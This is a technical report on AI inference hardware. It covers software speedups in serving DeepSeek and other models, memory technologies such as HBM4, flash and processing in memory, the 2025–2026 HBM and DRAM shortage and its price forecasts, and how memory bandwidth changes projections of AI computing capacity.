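InferenceX, the benchmark that includes AgentX, helps separate software gains from hardware gains. SemiAnalysis launched it in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explain in *InferenceMAX* that chips improve in yearly steps while software changes every day, so a single test soon goes out of date. The benchmark now reruns whenever a configuration changes, and its code and logs are public.

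The table shows gains during 2026 on the same types of chip. V4-Pro is the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, and the speeds in the third column are in tokens per second per user.

| Chip and model | Period | What the figure compares | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, V4-Pro | first month after release | throughput | over 100-fold | Shan and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X, Qwen3.5 | February to May | peak throughput per GPU | 4.9-fold | SemiAnalysis |
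| Nvidia GB300, V4-Pro | April to June | throughput at a speed of 40, no drafting | 2.1-fold | PyTorch |
| Nvidia GB300, V4-Pro | April to June | throughput at a speed of 80, with drafting | 2.6-fold | PyTorch |
| Nvidia B200, V4-Pro | April to June | throughput per megawatt at a speed of 50 | 1.7-fold | Shan and colleagues |

The hundredfold gain is so large mostly because the first version was slow. It gave each user only one or two tokens per second, because much of the model ran on general-purpose fallback code. AMD's engineers replaced that code and also reduced the experts' weights from 8 bits to 4.

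The GB300's headline gain was fivefold, from about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU to 11,200. But only the later result used drafting, so the like-for-like gains of 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold are better evidence of how much the rest of the software improved.

Software that already worked well therefore became about two to three times as fast in the first two months. That rate can't continue, because engineers remove the easiest inefficiencies soon after a new model comes out. Only part of the speedup came from saving memory, through 4-bit weights and through spreading experts over more GPUs so that each weight read serves more tokens. Other gains came from merging small programs, tuning settings and fixing bugs.

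Comparisons between chipmakers need more caution. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects that a cost comparison by Nvidia favoured Nvidia's chips by using 4-bit numbers and three drafted tokens. AMD has an interest in saying so, but it is right that the gains from drafting vary with the text and the settings.

Software may have more room to increase speed for a single user. Eight B200s can read 64 trillion bytes per second, and GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, needs about 42 GB of weights per token at 8 bits. If bandwidth were the only limit, the chips could generate about 1,500 tokens per second without drafting. The best conventional software on any chip in the 8-bit tests reached 136. TileRT, which runs all of decode as one continuous program, reached 494 on the eight B200s. Conventional software launches thousands of small programs in turn, and the pauses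 between them take up most of the time at this speed. But TileRT handles only one request per server, and each new model needs substantial engineering work.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Research such as Splitwise proposed in 2023 running prefill and decode on different machines. Large services now do this routinely, and SemiAnalysis lists it as a standard technique at the most prominent ones. Separating the phases keeps long prompts from interrupting other users' replies and lets the operator choose the batch size and hardware for each phase, but it doesn't reduce the memory a model needs.

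Prefill and decode also differ in power use. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured H100s running a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a batch size of 32. The chips drew 90 per cent of their power limit in prefill and 34 per cent in decode.

One drawback is that the cache has to cross a network. At 50 GB per second, sending a 100,000-token cache from the example model takes a third of a second, compared with 1.7 seconds to compute it. The operator also has to guess how many machines each phase needs. With GPUs, software can correct a wrong guess by reassigning machines to a different phase. SemiAnalysis argues that this flexibility is a major advantage over chips built for one phase, which may sit idle when the workload changes.

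### New memory and chip designs

When a dense model fills the memory, generating each token takes at least as long as reading the whole memory once. The table gives this minimum time for several designs. The figures for HBM4 and flash come from Ma and Patterson, those for HBM3E and small HBM from Adiletta and colleagues, and those for Cerebras from SemiAnalysis.

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Time to read all of it | Status |
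|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 48 | 1,280 | 38 milliseconds | product |
| HBM4 stack, maximum | 64 | 2,048 | 31 milliseconds | product |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 | 1,638 | 313 milliseconds | proposed design |
| Small HBM module | 0.77 | 256 | 3 milliseconds | model on paper |
| Cerebras CS-3, on-chip memory | 44 | 21,000,000 | 0.002 milliseconds | product |

HBM4 is the simplest improvement because existing software can use it unchanged. Nvidia's Rubin chips use it, and SemiAnalysis lists Rubin systems among the hardware InferenceX covers. HBM4 raises bandwidth and capacity by similar proportions, so the ratio between them changes only slightly.

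Cerebras avoids the bottleneck by building a processor from a whole silicon wafer and using the SRAM on it as main memory. According to SemiAnalysis, it serves dense models with 70 billion weights at speeds that no eight-GPU server can reach. But each wafer has limited memory capacity. Adiletta and colleagues note that a model of that size needs four wafers, or hundreds of Groq's processors, which also rely on SRAM. One 100,000-token cache from the example model would fill more than a third of a wafer. Ma and Patterson report that Cerebras and Groq both later had to add external DRAM.

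High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM, with about ten times HBM's capacity. But each read takes microseconds and returns 4,096 bytes, and repeated writing wears out the cells. It therefore suits weights, which don't change during inference, better than caches. Mixture-of-experts models would benefit most because their weights take up so much memory.

Ordinary programs would waste much of the flash memory's bandwidth. Chips multiply matrices in small blocks, and one row of a 128-by-128 block takes up only 128 bytes at 8 bits, so each flash read could fetch 32 times as much data as needed. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, systems that combined flash with HBM ran 1.62 to 6.69 times slower than those with HBM alone. Storing each block's numbers together and fetching them early cut the slowdown to 10 per cent or less, though nobody has yet shown this on real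 hardware.

Another approach is to move the arithmetic to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, which puts both on one die, from processing near memory, which puts them on separate dies close together. They estimate that processing in memory gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt and processing near memory 2 to 5 times, but they prefer processing near memory for data centres. With processing in memory, programmers would have to split the example model's weights into at least 1,000 pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. Its circuits are also slower because manufacturers have to build them with a process designed for DRAM.

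Patel and Singh are more optimistic. They call processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, though they see it as supplementing GPUs rather than replacing them. Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have developed such hardware, so the disagreement is mainly about whether language models can run efficiently on it. Stacking processors directly on memory avoids some of the problems but makes both harder to cool.

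Adiletta and colleagues propose a Reasoning Processing Unit, which would combine many small processors with HBM modules that have most of their capacity removed. A system that must generate a token every millisecond can use less than 3 per cent of an HBM3E stack's capacity, because it has no time to read the rest. A smaller module costs 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but provides five times the bandwidth per dollar. In simulation, the design ran a Llama model with 405 billion weights up to 45 times faster than H100s with the same power limit.

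That figure is less certain than the InferenceX results, because the chip and its memory don't exist. Some of the advantage may also come from poor software on the H100. The researchers measured H100s using only 32 per cent of their memory bandwidth during decode, and TileRT shows that better software can reduce this kind of loss. The design also suits fast replies for a few users better than many long contexts. The example model's weights alone would fill 92 of the small modules, and each 100,000-token cache would need another 22.

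### Whether the savings last

If engineers can keep making such savings, the memory limit may be temporary. The evidence for this is strong when the workload is fixed. If eight H100s ran V4.1-Flash with 4-bit weights and its separate lookup tables were stored elsewhere, the main weights would take up 276 GB. That would leave room for several thousand users with 100,000-token contexts, compared with 34 for the example model. With 3,900 users, the arithmetic would take at least a third as long as reading the entire memory. Memory could still be the limit, but the arithmetic circuits would be far busier than the 3.7 per cent in the example. DeepSeek now names the computation needed for prefill, alongside memory, as a main obstacle to cheaper service.

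On another view, developers use up each memory saving as soon as they make it. Patel, Xie and Bennett argue that developers respond to larger memories with larger models and longer contexts, and drop their memory-saving methods until space runs out again. They call this a "memory-Parkinson" dynamic, after Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available.

DeepSeek's record supports the first part of this argument. Its first general language model, from November 2023, accepted about 4,000 tokens, which took up 1.6 GB of memory. V4.1-Flash accepts a million, which take up 0.9 GB. So nearly all of the 437-fold saving per token has gone into longer contexts, at least for users who fill them. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the smaller cache with making million-token contexts routine.

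The latest memory saving was partly used for a larger model. V4.1-Flash has the same maximum context as V4-Flash but 268 billion more main weights. At 4 bits each, the extra weights take up 134 GB, which is as much memory as the smaller cache saves across 50 million tokens of context. A server holding fewer than 50 million tokens in memory therefore needs more memory for V4.1-Flash than for V4-Flash.

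The second part of the argument fits the evidence less well. As chips gained memory, DeepSeek added stronger memory-saving methods rather than relaxing the ones it had. DeepSeek may be unusual, since US export controls restrict China's access to HBM and give Chinese developers more reason to save memory. The largest US developers publish too little about their models to show whether they do the same.

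When developers use the saved memory for longer prompts, the memory is just as full, but the model is more useful because it can read a million tokens in the space that once held 4,000. Many users also stay well below the maximum length. The median AgentX prompt of 140,000 tokens would take up only 0.12 GB in V4.1-Flash, so most of the saving remains for work of that length.

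## The supply of memory chips since 2024

Better software lets each gigabyte of memory serve more users, but a few manufacturers determine how much memory is produced. They have struggled to meet demand for HBM since 2025, and ordinary DRAM became scarce soon afterwards.

### The three inputs of an accelerator

An accelerator has three main manufactured inputs, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks separately. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies, which contain the arithmetic circuits. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the HBM. TSMC then joins the two on an interposer, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version of this step is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

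None of these inputs can replace another. If a designer has logic dies for a million accelerators, packaging for 900,000 and HBM for 600,000, it can finish only 600,000, and buying more logic dies would not raise that number.

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each input went to the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, in 2025. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once.

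| Input | World supply for 2025 | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue, wafer prices and market share | about 12% |
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | Micron's estimates of the market | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | reported monthly capacity at the end of each year | over 90% |

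The supply figures cover slightly earlier periods than the calendar year, because TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI estimated demand by calculating chip sales from company revenues and converting them into component quantities using die sizes, memory per chip and the share of parts that work. It then repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from a plausible range for each uncertain input.

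Companies don't publish most of these numbers, so the shares could be off by several percentage points. Epoch AI also leaves out parts that Google and Amazon hold in stock, which probably makes its figures slightly low. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between 12 and 90 per cent.

However, a high share doesn't prove a shortage. HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, so the four designers would buy most of the supply even in a glut. The shares are more useful for showing how a designer can get more supply. It can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, who use most of them. To get more HBM, it has to wait for new production, because there are few other buyers to outbid.

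Buyers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reports that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC responded by quickly adding capacity. According to figures Epoch AI collected, it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers' share of the output then fell to between 80 and 85 per cent.

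High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest input during 2025, although sales to China had collapsed. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls closed that market. American chip designers bought more than enough to replace the lost sales, partly because each new chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB on the H200.

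Epoch AI's estimates of component costs show the same change. Each range in brackets reflects uncertainty in that component's cost alone.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

If HBM's cost is at one end of its range and every other cost is at the opposite end, HBM's share could be from 42 to 62 per cent in early 2024 and from 54 to 73 per cent in late 2025. Those ranges overlap, so the share may not have risen, but that would require an unlikely combination of errors. The four designers' total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that increase.

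HBM's larger share of component costs leaves chip designers more exposed to its price. At the late-2025 shares, doubling the price of HBM would raise the component cost of an average accelerator by 63 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for doubling the price of logic dies. The share grew partly because each chip carries more memory, so its growth doesn't measure how much HBM prices rose.

### Why makers can't quickly produce more

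The three HBM makers also dominate the market for ordinary DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8 per cent of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7 and Micron 20.6, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* puts the delay at two years or more, while 香港01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* gives three to five years from breaking ground to mass production.

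Memory makers also have reason to be cautious about building plants, because a plant ordered during a shortage may open after demand has fallen. Their last expansion ended in a glut, with 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock in early 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. IDC (2026), another market researcher, attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand but adds that the large producers have deliberately put profitability ahead of volume.

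In the short run, makers can produce more HBM mainly by cutting production of ordinary DRAM. Fortune (2026) explains that a maker's plants process a fixed number of wafers a year, which the maker can use for either HBM or ordinary DRAM. 香港01 estimates that a unit of HBM uses at least three times as much production capacity as a unit of ordinary DRAM. This fits the 16-layer example described earlier, in which larger dies and lower yields mean that HBM needs about 2.8 times as much silicon for each usable gigabyte.

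A Samsung executive expects HBM to make up nearly 30 per cent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. If those are shares of a fixed number of wafers, and HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, HBM output would rise by about half and ordinary DRAM output would fall by about an eighth. Total output in gigabytes would fall by about 8 per cent.

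Makers have less reason to switch when ordinary DRAM is expensive. With a three-to-one ratio, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Engadget puts the premium at roughly 30 per cent. If that is per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in more than twice as much as a wafer of HBM. SK hynix told investors in October that higher HBM4 prices in 2027 should narrow the gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. This implies that ordinary DRAM is ahead, presumably in revenue per wafer. The scarcity of ordinary memory therefore pushes up the price of HBM too.

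Data centres can't keep taking memory from other buyers indefinitely. CSIS expects them to use roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026. Taking all the rest would give them a one-time increase of only about 43 per cent.

### Fewer layers in each stack

Some buyers have responded by using less memory in each stack. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that SK hynix said some customers were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM to get more stacks from a limited supply of memory and build as many accelerators as possible.

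Two 12-layer stacks use as many dies as three 8-layer stacks. Each 8-layer stack holds a third less data if the dies are the same, but it can keep the same bandwidth because its connections don't have to change. Shorter stacks are also less likely to contain a bad layer. SK hynix expects the switch to 8 layers to coincide with its next generation of HBM, whose denser dies would make up for much of the lost capacity.

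The same article cites media reports that Nvidia has also lowered its bandwidth requirements for HBM4. If the reports are correct, the shortage is making some accelerators slower than their designers intended, as well as expensive.

### Prices and contracts in late 2026

JP Morgan expected DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be five times their 2024 level, according to Engadget. The increases have since become smaller. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026, or by 15 to 20 per cent with HBM included. For 2027, it forecasts rises of 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these rises would leave prices 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end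 of 2027 than a year earlier.

TrendForce gives a 2027 price range for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, 288 GB would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

Some types of memory are scarcer than others. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies began ordering less server DRAM and flash storage in the fourth quarter. Other cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, so TrendForce still expects DRAM supply to be tight in 2027, but it expects flash to return to oversupply and fall in price.

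*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports a more alarming forecast from industry sources, who expect DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. A fall of that size in total output seems unlikely, because SK hynix's shipments grew by about 10 per cent in the third quarter and TrendForce expects the industry's shipments to keep growing. The sources may mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts after the large cloud companies have taken their share.

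Memory makers have reportedly sold much of their 2027 output, but the figures differ in what they count as sold. SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, including volumes it was still negotiating. Its signed contracts, with 14 customers, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to SK hynix (2026). Micron has reportedly sold 75 per cent of its 2027 HBM output. The investment firm KB Securities says that almost 80 per cent of Samsung's 2027 memory is sold, while eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027* relays a newspaper report that all of Samsung's DRAM for that year is sold.

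SK hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That figure is weaker evidence of demand than signed contracts, some of which require deposits, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need or place the same order with two makers. Counterpoint Research warns of such double ordering in servers. Demand also depends on price. 香港01 reports that PC shipments fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because retail prices had risen.

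### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end tend to match the interests of the people making them. Memory makers benefit when people believe the shortage will last, because that belief supports their prices and shares. SK hynix's operating profit was 80 per cent of revenue in the third quarter. Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, notes that the company's chief executive gave his forecast on the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that the three makers oppose government intervention in the market.

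Buyers have the opposite interest to memory makers. Jason Chen, who runs the PC maker Acer, accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Outside forecasters mostly expect prices to peak earlier than the makers expect. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts a severe shortage in 2027 but is cautious about 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

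| Forecaster | Position | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | seller | demand exceeds supply through 2030 | SK hynix |
| Micron's chief executive | seller | supply much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Engadget |
| Acer's chief executive | buyer | prices could level off in 2027 | Engadget |
| Goldman Sachs | bank | 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM in 15 years | 第一财经 |
| Counterpoint | market researcher | prices steady from about mid-2027 | EconoTimes |
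| TrendForce, main case | market researcher | prices steady in late 2027 and falling in 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | market researcher | prices falling from the last quarter of 2027 | Tom's Hardware |

These forecasts are partly compatible, because prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce if they are high enough to drive some buyers out of the market. TrendForce and SK hynix disagree about 2028, when TrendForce expects new plants to open as demand grows more slowly. A shortage through 2027 therefore looks likely, but the claim that it will last until 2030 comes mainly from companies that would profit from a shortage.

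### Growth during the shortage

AI hardware has kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2022. It multiplied the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each type. The hardest part was separating Nvidia's H100 from the H200, because the company reports them together. Epoch AI estimated the split by fitting a gradual switch between the two to six public data points. The total includes any shipped chips that are still waiting for a data centre.

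The computing power added each quarter has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that it had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of Google chips shipped through Broadcom, which helps produce them, rose by about 65 per cent, and their total computing power doubled.

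The bandwidth and computing figures start in different years, so they don't show that memory has grown faster than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and the bandwidth trend includes that surge. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

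Growth might have been faster with more HBM, but shipment data can't show how much faster. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is consistent with a shortage, but growth also tends to slow as an industry expands from a small base.

Spending on components rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, about as fast as computing capacity, so the components for a given amount of computing power cost roughly the same in both years. Chip buyers normally expect that cost to fall. Most of the surge in memory prices came in 2026.

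TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that memory and flash would take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rose by half. Spending on processors, buildings and power together would therefore fall by about 9 per cent. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, $53 would go on these other items. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which $48 would go on them.

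That forecast is probably too high. TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts for both kinds of memory in November, and the bank Morgan Stanley puts memory at just over half of cloud companies' 2027 capital spending. But even under TrendForce's lower forecast, DRAM revenue would grow by 69 per cent to $1.15 trillion. SK hynix expects the amount of DRAM sold to grow by about 25 per cent in 2027. Together, these figures imply that the average price would be about 35 per cent higher than in 2026, so much of the extra spending would go towards higher prices rather than more memory.

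### Power, logic and money

Other inputs, such as electricity, could hold back AI hardware before memory does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses. Amazon reportedly stores accelerators until it has the power to run them. This is direct evidence that electricity can be the binding constraint, because more HBM would not help a company that can't switch on the chips it has.

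Cloud companies have been securing more power, though, and SK hynix told investors that the capacity they had secured had more than doubled in a year. SK hynix wants to show that its customers will need more memory, and secured capacity may take years to become available. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a lack of power hasn't stopped the largest sites from growing. However, a developer can break that record by concentrating chips in one place, even if the total supply is short.

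Advanced logic may become scarcer too. Epoch AI considers it less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 because AI chip designers used little of the supply. As Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, AI will take a larger share of advanced capacity. Once the designers have outbid most other customers, they will have to wait for new plants, as they already do for HBM.

Money is another possible limit. CSIS argues that higher memory prices do not constrain the largest buyers, although smaller companies and universities are less able to pay. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash flow from operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow to keep spending beyond that point. But if memory makes up half of their capital spending, a 20 per cent rise in its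 price means the same purchases require a budget 10 per cent larger.

The input that most limits growth can therefore differ between companies at the same time. The evidence points most strongly to HBM as the main limit on overall chip production in late 2026, while electricity already limits some operators. Relieving one shortage might also bring less growth than expected, because another input could soon become the limit.

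### The risk of too much memory

*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), another CSIS analysis, names future overcapacity as one of the risks of the present boom. Memory makers tend to order new plants when prices are high, so the plants open at about the same time. Counterpoint Research now expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 per cent a year, with the new supply arriving more than six months earlier than it previously thought. An earlier Counterpoint projection, cited by Maruccia in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, had output growing by about 7.5 per cent a year. The two projections may not measure exactly the same thing, but a change that large shows how uncertain supply forecasts are.

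Memory makers are trying to avoid a repeat of the 2023 slump. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK hynix will build the shells of its new plants early but open the clean rooms in stages, adding equipment only as demand requires. The company's five-year contracts also set a price range in advance, which limits its losses if the market falls.

These precautions protect makers more than customers. If AI spending slows, makers can leave clean rooms empty, and memory may stay more expensive than it would in an ordinary glut. If demand keeps growing, a finished shell shortens the wait for new capacity, but the maker still has to install equipment and raise the share of working chips before the plant adds much supply.

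## Projecting AI computing capacity when memory is the limit

Most forecasts of AI progress represent hardware by the number of arithmetic operations that developers can afford. They multiply three estimates:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The formula omits memory. That simplification is reasonable for training a large dense model, where arithmetic is usually the limit, but it can be badly wrong for serving agents with long contexts.

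### The usual forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then calculated when a developer could afford them. She assumed that operations per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, grows 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year from 2025 on.

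Current inputs are much higher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending on computing at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. With OpenAI's spending and the 2.1-fold yearly gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, effective compute would grow

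3 × 1.49 × 2.1 = 9.4-fold a year

The first two factors give 4.5-fold growth in physical computing power. Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's growth at around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, based on the electrical capacity of its data centres, which roughly agrees. The third factor is less certain, because much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on budgets continuing to grow. OpenAI also spends part of the money on running models rather than training them.

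### What a dollar of AI chips buys

To get the 49 per cent figure, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. It first multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works on, so doubling the speed by halving the bits does not raise the result. The result rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The 90 per cent range for the growth rate is 36 to 66 per cent.

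That average combines two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A hundredfold gain would take 79 years at the first rate and under 7 at the second.

The table shows totals of Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures. The growth in added computing power equals the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar.

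| Year | Spending on AI chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in computing capacity in 2024, and better chips accounted for slightly more than half of the growth in 2025. Spending can't triple every year for long, while performance per dollar depends on how often new generations of chips arrive and how much of the gain the chip designer keeps as profit.

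The average also depends on who makes the chips. Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. If Google's share of the market grew, the average would improve even without technical progress.

### Adding memory to the forecast

A chip's peak arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to its value. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers when US export rules limited arithmetic speed. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory (96 GB) and bandwidth (4 trillion bytes per second). By Epoch AI's measure, it provides about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100.

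The ranking reverses for long contexts. Suppose eight H20s run the 70-billion-weight example model for users with 100,000-token contexts. Their memory has room for 42 users, compared with 34 on eight H100s, and the decode formulas give a total of about 1,770 tokens per second, compared with 1,450. Epoch AI lists the H20 at $12,000, less than half the price of an H100, so it produces about 2.6 times as many tokens per dollar. A forecast based on peak arithmetic would underestimate the H20's output relative to the H100 by a factor of eight. The same forecast would be about right for reading long prompts or training a dense model.

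The same problem affects the trend over time. In the example above, eight H200s would produce about 50% more tokens than eight H100s because their memory is faster. Epoch AI's price-performance series doesn't include this gain because it treats the two chips as one and uses the H100's specifications.

The step to Blackwell has the opposite effect. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as many bit-operations as one spent on an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the GB300's peak as 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and a 72-chip system's bandwidth as 576 trillion bytes per second, or 8 trillion per chip. The GB300 therefore does 3.8 times as many bit-operations per second as the H100, which implies that it costs about 1.6 times as much. It has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth, so bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold, and hardly at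 all compared with an H200 at the H100's price.

A forecast can allow for this by applying the roofline model to each token:

tokens per second = the smaller of (FLOP/s / operations per token) and (bandwidth / bytes per token)

If arithmetic limits a job's speed, memory can lag for a while before it slows the job. Suppose a job does 900 operations per byte, about three times the H100's ridge point. If arithmetic speed per chip outgrows bandwidth by a factor of 4.7 in ten years, as it did in Ma and Patterson's comparison at constant precision, the job will become memory-bound in about seven years. At the faster rate from Gholami and colleagues, it would take three and a half years.

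Most services do some work of each kind, so their times add up. Suppose a machine now spends half its time on prefill, which arithmetic limits, and half on decode, which bandwidth limits. Over ten years, Epoch AI's trends for single chips would make arithmetic 20 times as fast and bandwidth 5.4 times as fast. The same work would then take

0.5/20 + 0.5/5.4 = 0.118

of the original time, so the new machine would be about 8.5 times as fast. A forecast based only on arithmetic would say 20 times, and one based only on bandwidth would say 5.4. Decode would by then take up nearly 80 per cent of the machine's time.

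Forecasts also need to account for how software changes memory use, because measures of algorithmic efficiency count only operations. An effective-compute forecast would miss almost all of DeepSeek's 437-fold cut in cache per token. Leaving out memory can therefore make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Forecasters can instead track what users pay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines benchmark scores with historical prices to estimate how quickly the price of a fixed level of model performance falls. Prices reflect savings in both arithmetic and memory, but also cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. A forecaster who multiplied the fall in prices by the 49 per cent gain in hardware would count hardware gains twice.

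### When capacity will be a hundred times as large

At a constant growth rate, the time to a hundredfold gain is

years = ln(100) / ln(growth per year)

The table applies this to six published trends, starting from the end of 2026. The two for single chips are from Gholami and colleagues.

| Quantity | Growth | Years to a hundredfold gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of one chip | 1.6-fold every two years | 20 | 2046 |
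| Performance per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | 12 | 2038 |
| Arithmetic speed of one chip | 3.0-fold every two years | 8 | 2035 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 5 | end of 2031 |
| Total computing capacity | 3.3-fold a year | 4 | late 2030 |
| Total memory bandwidth shipped | 4.1-fold a year | 3 | early 2030 |

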